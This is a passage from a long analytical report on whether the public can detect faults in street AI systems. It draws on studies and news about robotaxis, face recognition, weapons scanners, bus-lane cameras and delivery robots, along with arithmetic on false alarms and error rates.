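The study covered only one register entry, for a welfare tool, and its eight participants were specialists rather than members of the public. It did not test whether anyone could use the register to recognise a fault. Still, if an ombudsman's staff struggle with an entry when they have three hours, a pedestrian with a phone is unlikely to do better. The pedestrian would also have to work out which entry described the box on the lamppost, though a QR code on the box could at least solve that problem.

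One better template is a standard developed by a network of European cities. It covers performance monitoring, human intervention and ways to object, according to Peljto and colleagues, but cities use it voluntarily. The research they review suggests that registers are more useful inside government, because filling in an entry makes officials consider whether a system is justified and what its risks are. That may prevent some faults even if no resident reads the entry.

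### Lights and numbers on vehicles

Most robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors and company branding, but other vehicles are harder to classify. Taylor and colleagues observe that it is far from obvious whether a given vehicle in the street is using AI. A private car that can drive itself for part of a trip may have a person in the driver's seat and look like any other car.

Carmakers have proposed external lights that show when an automated system is driving. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to fit turquoise ones. It chose turquoise because drivers would not confuse it with brake lights, indicators or emergency vehicles. California's permission covered test cars for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. Both permissions applied only to Mercedes-Benz, and neither they nor the federal lighting standard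 required robotaxi companies to fit such lights.

A turquoise light would show a driver waiting behind a stationary car that software, not the person in the front seat, was in control, but it would not show whether the software was working properly. The light would look the same whether the car was waiting for a cyclist the driver couldn't see or was stuck. Engineers could add a signal for the car's next planned move, but if the software had misread the road, the signal would show the mistaken plan.

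Names and numbers are more useful once someone has decided to report a fault. Every robotaxi has a number plate. Cruise, an American company that suspended its driverless service in October 2023, also displayed a name on each car's bodywork. An operator could probably find the right car in its logs from the time and place alone. The number matters more when several cars from one fleet are present, as at the intersection where two Waymos blocked traffic for 50 minutes.

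Delivery robots usually have no number plate, but Virginia's 2017 law requires them to carry a clearly visible marker with the owner's name and contact details and a unique device number. This design is unusually good for reporting because a pedestrian blocked by a robot can learn from one label which robot it is and whom to call.

### Maps made by volunteers

Where operators publish little, volunteers have looked for equipment themselves. In 2021 Amnesty International started Decode Surveillance NYC, in which volunteers marked the cameras they could see in Google Street View images of New York intersections. They recorded each camera's type and whether it was attached to a building or to street equipment such as a pole. Three volunteers examined each intersection, and Amnesty used the median of their counts, which limited the effect of a single wrong count. More than 7,000 volunteers took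 part and recorded over 25,500 cameras.

DeFlock maps automatic number-plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles and convert their plates into text. The project is named after Flock Safety, an American company that makes many of them. A reader is often a black camera on a pole with a solar panel. Contributors look for readers along roads and add their position, direction and manufacturer to OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. Nobody has to check an entry before it appears on the map, but other contributors can correct or delete it. By 2025 the map held tens of thousands of readers.

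Both methods miss equipment that volunteers cannot see or have not visited, and old images may show cameras that have since been removed. An area may be empty on the DeFlock map because it has no readers or because it has no volunteers to map them. Amnesty's map is also limited because a camera can look the same whether or not police run its video through face recognition software.

The maps also cannot reveal errors. Suppose a plate reader mistakes a B for an 8 and police stop the wrong driver. To detect the mistake, someone would have to compare the photograph with the text the software produced, and both are in the operator's database. A map could still help the driver afterwards by showing which reader probably photographed the car, and so which records to ask for.

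### Operators' objections to fuller disclosure

Operators often give security as a reason for withholding information. *Tell people that you are watching* (2016), by the UK's surveillance camera regulator, describes a council that cited the sensitive nature of CCTV when it refused to say why its cameras were not working. The regulator wanted organisations to publish the number of their cameras, their policies and their privacy assessments, partly to save the time they spend answering requests for this information. A council has reasonable grounds for not telling thieves that a camera is broken, but those grounds largely disappear once the camera is repaired. The council could then publish what went wrong and how long the fault lasted.

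The risk of evasion is a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. A map of the monitored zones at a station like Willesden Green would help fare dodgers, but a yearly count of false alerts would not. Publishing the miss rate might encourage some people to take a chance, but it would not tell them how to avoid detection.

Adding more signs could also lead people to read fewer of them. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people become so used to notices that they stop seeing them, and recommends standard labels. On a street with ten sensors, one sign with familiar icons and a single telephone number could replace ten long notices, provided the operators agreed on who would answer the calls.

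Finally, documentation takes work. De Troya and colleagues accept that cities cannot disclose everything, because the data are sensitive, source code explains little without the data, and many public bodies are short of staff. A register entry would need only two more lines to give an error rate and name the office that handles complaints. But the city would first have to count the errors, and according to the assessment of Avola, it did not track them.

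## Face recognition, scanners and camera fines: how their errors come to light

London's Metropolitan Police count the false alerts from their live facial recognition cameras and publish the total. From September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to the force's announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The announcement gives no figure for people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert.

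### One face check, step by step

A check begins when software finds a face in video of someone walking towards a camera. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It compares this template with that of every photograph on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. One common score treats the two lists as arrows from the same point and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

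The operator chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert only when a score reaches it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An officer or shop worker then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

| Step | What a passer-by sees | What the person scanned sees | What the operator sees |
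|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A camera, and perhaps a sign | The same | The video |
| Template | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, as the software does this automatically |
| Similarity score and threshold | Nothing | Nothing | The threshold, and scores that reach it |
| Alert | Nothing | Nothing | Both pictures |
| Human check | Nothing | Nothing | The decision to accept or reject the match |
| Approach | Staff talking to someone | The stop, and any reason staff give | The result of any identity check |
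| No alert | Someone walking past | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

The first sign of a match that a passer-by can see is officers approaching someone, which looks like any other stop. Even if the officers let the person go, the match was probably correct. POST counts 2,067 correct alerts in the Met's year but only 962 arrests. Some people are on the watchlist so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order, and officers can let them go if they are. The Met spoke to only six people because of false alerts. If officers spoke to only half of the roughly 1,100 people they correctly matched but did not arrest, about 99% of the people they stopped and released had been correctly matched.

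The person stopped is much better placed to recognise a false match, but may not be able to end the stop. According to the South East Londoner, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents. The public learned about the stop because Thompson took the police to court with Big Brother Watch's support.

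### Observers at London's police trials

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) contains the most detailed independent observations of such checks. Between June 2018 and February 2019, Fussey and Murray's team watched six of the Met's ten test deployments, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. They sat in the control rooms, attended briefings and talked to officers on the street, so they could follow each alert from the screen to the identity check.

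Of the 42 matches analysed, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 they stopped showed that the software had correctly matched eight to the watchlist and wrongly matched 14, almost two-thirds.

Nobody watching from the street could have worked out these figures. At the first Soho deployment, the software matched someone to the wrong watchlist entry, but officers arrested the person after a fingerprint check showed that police wanted them for something else. An onlooker would have thought the software had worked. In Romford, the software correctly matched someone whose case the courts had already dealt with. Officers took no action because the watchlist was out of date, and an onlooker could easily have mistaken the match for an error.

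The study covered only 42 matches, so its estimate of the error rate is rough, and the software is now several years old. The researchers could not count people the software missed because they saw only what reached the control room. The Met chose not to respond to a draft of the study.

Campaigners from Big Brother Watch observed some of the same deployments from the street. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, told Fussey and Murray about a man in Romford who had a scarf over his mouth and chin, swore after police goaded him, and received a £90 fine. Police said he had been aggressive and abusive. One of the researchers viewed unreleased news footage, which showed an escalating confrontation and an officer photographing the man with a handheld device, which found no match.

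The campaigners could see how officers treated somebody who avoided the cameras, and a national newspaper repeated their account almost word for word. The campaigners also reported that plain-clothes officers had stopped and fingerprinted a 14-year-old boy in school uniform after a false match. But from the street they could not count the alerts that officers had rejected in the van. Neither they nor the researchers could see who had walked past undetected.

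### Current police figures

The Met's false alerts have become much rarer. In 2024 the force told the BBC that one in 40 alerts was false. In the year to September 2025, ten of its 2,077 alerts were false, or about one in 208. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, put the number of false alerts "last year" at 12 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, which announced that a court had found the force's policy lawful. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, produced one false alert while more than 470,000 people walked past.

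A face recognition system can have a low false alert rate per face even if all its alerts are wrong. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that British Transport Police, who cover the railways, had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003% of faces, the same rate that the Met advertises. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest.

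Those figures don't show whether anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations. To count misses, testers have to send known people past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police did this with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the laboratory's 2023 results, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6. If the cameras did equally well on the street, the Met's 2,067 correct alerts would mean they missed about 255 people, roughly 25 for every false alert. The true number could be higher or lower, because thresholds, crowds and lighting vary.

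Police records also showed a possible bias that no passer-by could have detected. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on the share of people scanned who were Black. If it was half, eight or more of the ten cases would involve Black people by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If it was 40%, this would happen about 1.2% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but they are a good reason to keep checking.

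Essex Police paused their deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### How a threshold exchanges false matches for missed people

A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people on the watchlist. This trade-off can be estimated from Fussey and Murray's list of similarity scores for each alert at four deployments in Soho and Romford. Officers there stopped nine people wrongly and eight correctly with the threshold at 0.55. The table shows how many of these 17 matches would have remained at higher thresholds, assuming that officers acted only on alerts.

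| Threshold | Wrong stops | Correct matches | Correct matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the actual setting) | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Raising the threshold to 0.60 would have prevented eight of the nine wrong stops but missed two correct matches. Raising it to 0.64 would have prevented the last wrong stop but missed three more correct matches. Police arrested all five people in the bottom right-hand cell. At 0.64, those five would have walked past without being stopped, and an observer in the street would have noticed only that the wrong stops had ended.

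The table leaves out anyone on the watchlist who scored below 0.55, because the software raised no alert for them. It also cannot be applied to the Met's current system, which typically uses a threshold of 0.64, because newer software may score the same pair of photographs differently.

The size of the watchlist affects false matches as well. If each comparison has a small chance f of producing a false match, and the watchlist has W photographs, the chance of a false alert for a passer-by who is not on it is

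1 − (1 − f)^W ≈ W × f

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the chance of a false alert at a threshold of 0.6 rose tenfold, from about one in 60,000 with 1,000 photographs on the watchlist to one in 6,000 with 10,000, as the formula predicts. Fussey and Murray found no clear link between the size of the watchlist and the number of alerts, but their 46 alerts were probably too few to reveal one. Passers-by cannot see the threshold or the watchlist, so they would not know if police changed either.

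### Face recognition in shops

In British shops, errors have mostly come to light because people went to the press after staff ejected them. In 2025 staff at two Home Bargains branches in Greater Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave without explaining why. After repeatedly emailing the chain and Facewatch, she learned that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls. She checked her bank account and found she had paid for them. As in Byron Long's case, the mistake was probably in the watchlist, not in the match.

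Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because some people will be too embarrassed to complain and others may never find out that face recognition was involved.

A trial in New Zealand produced better figures because a regulator monitored it. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, ran face recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports almost 226 million scans, many of them of the same people, and 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. The other 534 alerts, or 31%, were not confirmed.

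Supermarket staff in Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those shoppers to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The privacy commissioner attributed all nine mistakes to human error and found that the trial complied with privacy law. A woman wrongly ejected from a Rotorua supermarket took her case to a human rights tribunal and argued that the technology was discriminatory. Foodstuffs had gathered no evidence on racial bias by the end of the trial, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*.

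The total of nine may be too low. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical reading of the full inquiry report, points out that the inquiry listed up to 13 failures of the checking procedure and another 104 cases with incomplete notes. In 31 of those 104, staff had approached someone but had not recorded whether the match was right. Many of these cases may have been correct matches with poor paperwork, so all 117 should not be counted as misidentifications. But even the operator could not say exactly how many customers its staff had wrongly approached.

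Sagen also cites the trial's independent evaluator, who thought face recognition had most likely increased the chance of a false approach because staff were approaching more people. Only 67% of the customers surveyed knew that their store used the technology, so some of those approached may not have known that software was involved.

Foodstuffs raised its threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reported that no further harmful misidentifications followed. The threshold is now 93%, which Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) calls an "accuracy level". The figure is a minimum similarity score, not the probability that a match is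 right. During the trial, when the threshold was 90% or more, staff confirmed only 69% of alerts.

The company's privacy rules also limit what anyone can check later. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes it within 60 seconds, so no one can go back and look for people it missed. It deletes the pictures from an alert at midnight and keeps a written record for three years. A shopper who complains the next morning would have to rely on the store's separate security cameras for any pictures of the incident.

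In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said in its 2023 complaint that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The chain discouraged employees from telling customers or the press about the system, so a customer accused of an earlier theft had no reason to suspect a software error.

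Rite Aid itself could easily have found some of its face recognition system's errors. According to the FTC, the system once raised more than 900 alerts for the same photograph in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so some of the alerts had to be false. A customer would have seen at most one confrontation, while the company had all the alerts but did not track how many were false. The public learned of the system from a Reuters investigation in 2020, and the FTC later banned the chain from using face recognition for five years.

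### How many false matches human reviewers catch

Operators reply that a person checks each match before anyone acts on it. Rowley said trained officers review every alert, and Foodstuffs requires two trained employees to agree. The evidence suggests that these checks help, but how much they help varies widely.

In the London trials, officers rejected no matches until midway through the third deployment. If all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, they caught just over half of the 30 false matches. Their briefings may have made them less willing to question matches. Officers heard that an alert was never enough by itself, but in one briefing they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

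Time pressure also weakened the check. People walk out of sight quickly, so the control room sometimes radioed a description to the street before it finished comparing the pictures. When officers in the van disagreed, stopping the person became the practice, which Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene".

Reviewers also doubted correct matches. In Soho, one officer was concluding that the age difference was too great when a colleague who had already left the van stopped the person and confirmed the match. In Romford, the control room rejected another correct match, but officers with a handheld device stopped the person anyway. A slower and stricter review would therefore have prevented some wrong stops but missed more correct matches.

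In the Met's more recent figures, the system falsely matched ten people, and officers did not stop four of them. Human review therefore prevented at most four of ten wrong stops. The number may be this low partly because a high threshold removes the easy cases. The remaining false matches are likely to involve people who really do look alike, which are the hardest for an officer to reject.

The New Zealand figures look much better. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false and staff acted on only nine, staff caught 98% of the false alerts. The incomplete notes make that figure uncertain, but staff probably caught most false alerts before they affected a customer. Shop staff can also watch someone on camera while checking an alert, which is harder for police in a busy street.

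Human review is much less useful when the reviewer treats the match as proof. According to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, police in Jacksonville, Florida, used face recognition results as grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the US. Detectives in such cases usually compare a crime scene picture with a database, sometimes weeks later, so nobody near the camera sees the match or the arrest that follows.

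### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

False alarms from a weapons scanner are easier to recognise. When a guard searches the bag, both the guard and the bag's owner can see that it contains, for example, an umbrella and no gun. People waiting behind them may see this too.

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested scanners made by the American company Evolv at 20 subway stations for about a month. They scanned 2,749 passengers. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to police figures released that October. False alarms occurred in 4.3% of scans and made up 91% of all alarms. Police declined to say whether the knives were legal to carry.

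The public could see each false alarm but depended on the police to calculate the overall rate. The average station had about six false alarms in the whole month, so a commuter might have seen one search without knowing whether it was typical.

The figures cannot show how many weapons the scanners missed. To estimate that number, the police would have had to search a sample of passengers who didn't set off an alarm, or stage incidents as TfL did at Willesden Green. Otherwise a miss becomes known only if somebody later uses or finds the weapon. In October 2022, for example, a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife through an Evolv scanner at school and stabbed another student with it.

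### Wrongful fines from cameras on buses

New York's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. Software from the company Hayden AI identifies possible violations, city staff review the evidence, and the owner receives a ticket by post. In 2024 the system led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets that the reviewers failed to catch, including about 870 for vehicles that had been parked legally.

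Pedestrians would have had little chance of noticing these errors. They would have seen a legally parked car and a passing bus, with no sign that the software had recorded a violation. The owners found out from the ticket, which gave the date, the place and photographs of the car. They could compare the pictures with the parking signs and ask for a hearing, and the chance to save at least $50 gave them a good reason to look closely.

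People who see the photograph used against them can spot an error that a human reviewer missed. In 2023 the Dutch driver Tim Hansen received a €380 fine for holding a phone while driving. He looked up the picture and saw that he had been scratching his head with an empty hand. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. During questioning, he held the suspect's picture next to his face to show that it was somebody else. He could do this only because a detective had shown him the picture, after he had spent a night in custody.

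A driver can study a ticket at home and show it to a friend or a lawyer. Somebody stopped in a shop often has no such information. Staff may not mention face recognition, there may be no document to take home, and the customer has to respond immediately in front of other people.

Fines still reveal only some errors. Some drivers pay without looking at the photographs, especially when the fine is small. If the software misses a car blocking a bus lane, the car's owner receives no letter and has no reason to complain. Passengers on the delayed bus can see the car, but they cannot tell whether the owner will be fined.

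Shops could adopt part of this approach. If Rite Aid used such a system after the ban, the FTC's order required it to notify customers when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of a match, and to answer complaints in writing. Sharing the photographs would be harder because, unlike a parking ticket, which shows the driver's own car, the watchlist picture in a false match shows another person, and the shop may have no right to give it to a stranger.

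## Noticing a fault and recognising it as one

A passer-by often has only a few seconds to watch the machine and, unlike a driver who gets a camera fine, has no photograph to study. They have to notice the event, which mostly takes attention, and then recognise it as a fault, which takes some idea of what the machine should have done.

### Missing things in plain sight

People can fail to notice something in full view because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Chabris and colleagues (2011) tested this outdoors, after a criminal case in which a police officer said he had not noticed a fight near him. Participants jogged behind an experimenter and counted how often he touched his hat. About 8 metres from the path, two students pretended to beat up a third. Chabris told the University of Illinois that they were "kicking and punching and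 yelling and coughing".

Discover's *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight* reports that 35% of the joggers noticed the fight at night and 56% noticed it in daylight while they were counting. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 72% noticed it in daylight when they had nothing to count, so more than a quarter still missed a noisy fight.

A stalled robotaxi should be easier to notice than the fight, because it may stay in place for many minutes and block people's way. But a car that rolls through a crossing without stopping is in view for only a few seconds, much like the fight.

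*Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other field studies in which pedestrians missed a clown on a unicycle and money attached to a tree, especially if they were on the phone. Simons and Schlosser (2017) note in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* that pedestrians have also walked around an obstacle without realising it. Someone could presumably step around a stranded delivery robot without noticing it, and so not report it.

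Training does not reliably help people notice unexpected things. Simons and Schlosser left a gun in plain view on the dashboard of a car during a simulated traffic stop, and only 67% of experienced police officers and 42% of trainees noticed it. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 171 people monitored security camera footage, and 66% failed to report an unexpected event. They missed it more often when it was unrelated to their task (79%) than when it was related (55%), and experienced camera operators did no better than novices.

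A faulty machine is irrelevant to what most people on a street are doing unless it gets in their way. Even people whose jobs require them to watch the road may miss faults or not report them. Bus drivers in Austin, Texas, for example, reported none of the robotaxi violations that cameras had recorded.

### Ghost drivers

Researchers have also tested whether people notice something odd about a car itself. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat. He drove up to a crossing on the Stanford campus just as pedestrians reached it. The team filmed 67 people who met the car and interviewed 30 of them. Of those interviewed, 24 (80%) had noticed that the car appeared to have no driver, and 26 (87%) thought it was driving itself.

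Those figures would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. The car had sensors on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car", and the driver accelerated in a way that would attract attention. Two more people believed the car was driving itself than had noticed the empty seat, so the sensors and stickers probably helped convince some of them. The interviewers eventually asked people directly whether they could tell that there was no driver.

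In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) used a similar costume to hide the driver of a grey Toyota on a Dutch campus. Each of 37 cyclists passed the car four times, twice with the driver hidden. Interviewers then asked open questions, such as whether anything had stood out. Only 11 cyclists (30%) mentioned the missing driver, and another said he had noticed only that the car was white, although it was grey.

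Some cyclists may have noticed the empty seat without mentioning it, so 30% is a minimum. The cyclists' eye movements suggest they did see the car itself. They looked at it at least once in 88% of passes, but spent only 27% of the ten seconds before each encounter looking at it.

Berge and colleagues then told the cyclists that the car sometimes drove itself, and asked them to call out whether they saw a driver. The cyclists spent 45% of the time looking at the car and gave the right answer in 93% of passes. Telling them what to look for made a large difference, which is encouraging for cities that want residents to watch for a particular fault. The conditions were easy, though, because the car moved at about 10 km/h and the researchers had closed the path to other traffic.

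### Judging a machine by what a person would do

An empty driver's seat is normal in a robotaxi, so people have to judge from the car's driving whether something is wrong. Most can only compare it with a human driver, which works well when any competent person would have acted differently. In September 2022 a delivery robot hesitated at the police tape around a crime scene and then drove under it, and onlookers needed no knowledge of robotics to find this strange. In May 2025 a Waymo drove past the barricades at a car-free street event in Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymos haven’t caused crashes in Atlanta so far* (2025).

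The comparison is less reliable when a correct action looks odd. People in Atlanta posted videos of Waymos that had stopped in the middle of an intersection or in an empty lane. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher replied that such a car might be waiting because of "unseen obstacles or ambiguous traffic control", consulting remote staff, or waiting to pull over because someone had left a door open.

Any of these explanations could be true of a particular car, but an onlooker cannot check them, and together they would excuse almost any stationary Waymo. They are more convincing for a ten-second stop than for a 50-minute stop at a green light. A car that waits in a traffic lane for advice from remote staff obstructs other drivers even if it is following its design, so an onlooker who misjudges the cause may still be right to report the obstruction.

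When a car makes a small movement, a deliberate signal and a detection error could look much the same from the kerb. Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, told Michigan Public (2024) that the company's cars may "nudge a little bit forward" at intersections to show pedestrians and other drivers that they are about to turn. On the second day of the Stanford experiment, the hidden driver stopped and then briefly started again just as a pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate an unreliable pedestrian detector.

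Witnesses sometimes have no human habit to compare a machine's behaviour with. Lynne Hardy, a pedestrian in Atlanta, watched a Waymo meet a delivery robot in a crosswalk. The Waymo did not stop, and the robot halted and backed up. A driver should stop for a person on a crossing, but few people have a settled view on whether a driverless car should stop for a delivery robot. The Waymo may have failed to detect the robot, or its software may have correctly calculated that there was room to pass.

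People may also hold machines to a lower standard. Although the Stanford car sometimes crept towards pedestrians, only one person seemed upset, and even that person was forgiving: "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". When asked whether the car had done what they expected, only one of the 22 people who answered said no, though not all of them had met it on the day it drove erratically. These were mostly people at a Silicon Valley university in 2015, when such cars were new to them. Drivers who have since been stuck behind robotaxis are probably less patient.

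Other faults look normal when seen only once. In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive in Atlanta complained that empty Waymos kept circling through their cul-de-sac. One neighbour counted about 50 between six and seven in the morning, according to Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*. A visitor who saw one of them turn round and leave would have had no reason to report it. WSB-TV reported that residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but that the large groups had appeared only in the last couple of weeks. The residents, who are a good example of Jacobs's "natural proprietors", could therefore tell that something had changed.

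### Sleeping passengers

A robotaxi can work properly while its passenger appears to be in trouble. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on his way home from a party. A remote Waymo assistant tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 calls about such "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there.

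The assistants who make these calls work for the operator and can see passengers through cameras in the car, but they cannot always tell whether someone is breathing. When they can't, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the passengers need to go to hospital, according to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

A pedestrian looking through the window would have even less information, because they would not know that the trip had ended an hour earlier or that the passenger had ignored several calls. They might reasonably walk past a medical emergency because it looked like a nap, or call an ambulance for somebody who was only tired.

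### A stuck robot that asked for help

In *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when a machine is visibly stuck. They built a white robot that looked like a delivery robot, steered it by remote control on a university campus in Sydney, and stopped it in front of a puddle with leaves in it. A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help, and could answer by speaking.

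Passers-by helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. Most people walked past without noticing it, so the researchers added a waving flagpole and later a beep. The beep made more people look but did not lead to many more offers of help.

The study's counts of foot traffic allow a rough estimate of how rare help was.

| Location | Passers-by per minute | Hours | Estimated passers-by | Times people helped |
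|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | 7.3 | 6.5 | 2,850 | 14 |
| Main path from public transport | 28.2 | 5.5 | 9,310 | 10 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 3.5 | 1,050 | 5 |

That is about one intervention for every 455 passers-by. The main path had almost four times as much traffic as the pavement but slightly fewer interventions per hour (1.8 compared with 2.2), so a much smaller share of the people on it intervened. The numbers are small and the robot's signals differed between sessions, but the result suggests that a crowd of commuters adds fewer useful observers than one would expect from its size.

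Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to somebody else or they felt unqualified. Some people took the waving flag for a greeting and the beep for a warning to keep clear. Others thought the robot was being tested and looked around for whoever was in charge.

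Some people who would not touch an expensive robot might still have reported the problem by phoning a number printed on it. But the nine who saw no need for help would have seen nothing to report, even though the robot was signalling that it was stuck.

### Detecting failures from people's faces

Engineers have tried having robots detect failures from people's reactions, to avoid depending on people's decisions. This seems most promising when people are already paying attention. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 49 people who ordered from it. It made 43 errors, some of them programmed, such as failing to put a cup under the machine. People reacted visibly to 42 of the 43, on average 19 seconds after the error first became recognisable.

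These people were users rather than bystanders, since they had ordered a drink and were waiting for it, but some still mistook three of the robot's correct actions for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, took two at a time so that hot drinks would not burn anyone, and pulled hard on the capsule dispenser.

Their faces were also hard to interpret. People smiled during 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the interactions. Grimaces were more informative, since they appeared only during errors. Groups said something informative about 96% of errors, such as what had caused them, compared with 15% for people on their own. Two witnesses who can discuss what they saw may therefore give a more useful report than one.

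Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, studied onlookers rather than users. They showed 54 people up to 46 short clips, 40 of which showed robots or humans failing at something, and recorded 2,452 reactions through the viewers' webcams. They trained a small neural network to detect from a single video frame whether a viewer was reacting to a failure. Between 90% and 96% of its detections were correct, depending on how they labelled the frames.

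The result shows that faces carry information about failures, but it gives little evidence of how well the method would work in a street. The viewers were sitting in front of a screen with nothing else to watch, and the researchers had chosen clips in which the failure was clear. Even so, some viewers never reacted. The network's main test also used frames from people whose faces were in its training data.

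In *Why the face?*, a later study, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded faces from below with a camera worn around the neck. Their model outperformed standard methods based on ordinary video and worked especially well on people it had been trained on, but passers-by would not be wearing the camera.

### Why most reports of a rare fault can be wrong

Two numbers describe how well an observer recognises faults. The hit rate is the share of faulty events that the observer calls faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that the observer calls faulty.

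A high hit rate is good evidence that people can recognise a fault only if the false-alarm rate is low. Berge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognised a driver when there was one, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. In their own experiment, the cyclists who were looking for a driver did much better. They recognised 64 of 68 empty seats, a hit rate of 94%, and wrongly called the seat empty in five of the 68 passes with a visible driver, a false-alarm rate of 7%.

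When faults are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can make most reports wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people watch a robotaxi go past 10,000 times and that it does something wrong in ten of those passes. Observers have a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and they report everything they take for a fault. They correctly report five of the ten faults, but they also report about 100 of the 9,990 normal passes. Only five of the roughly 105 reports, or 4.8%, are correct.

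In general, if p is the share of events that are faulty, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are right is

h × p / [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

The table shows how that share changes in the same 10,000 passes.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous faults | 50% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
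| Ambiguous faults, but observers catch them all | 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Ambiguous faults, after a check of video | 45% | 0.05% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Blatant faults | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |

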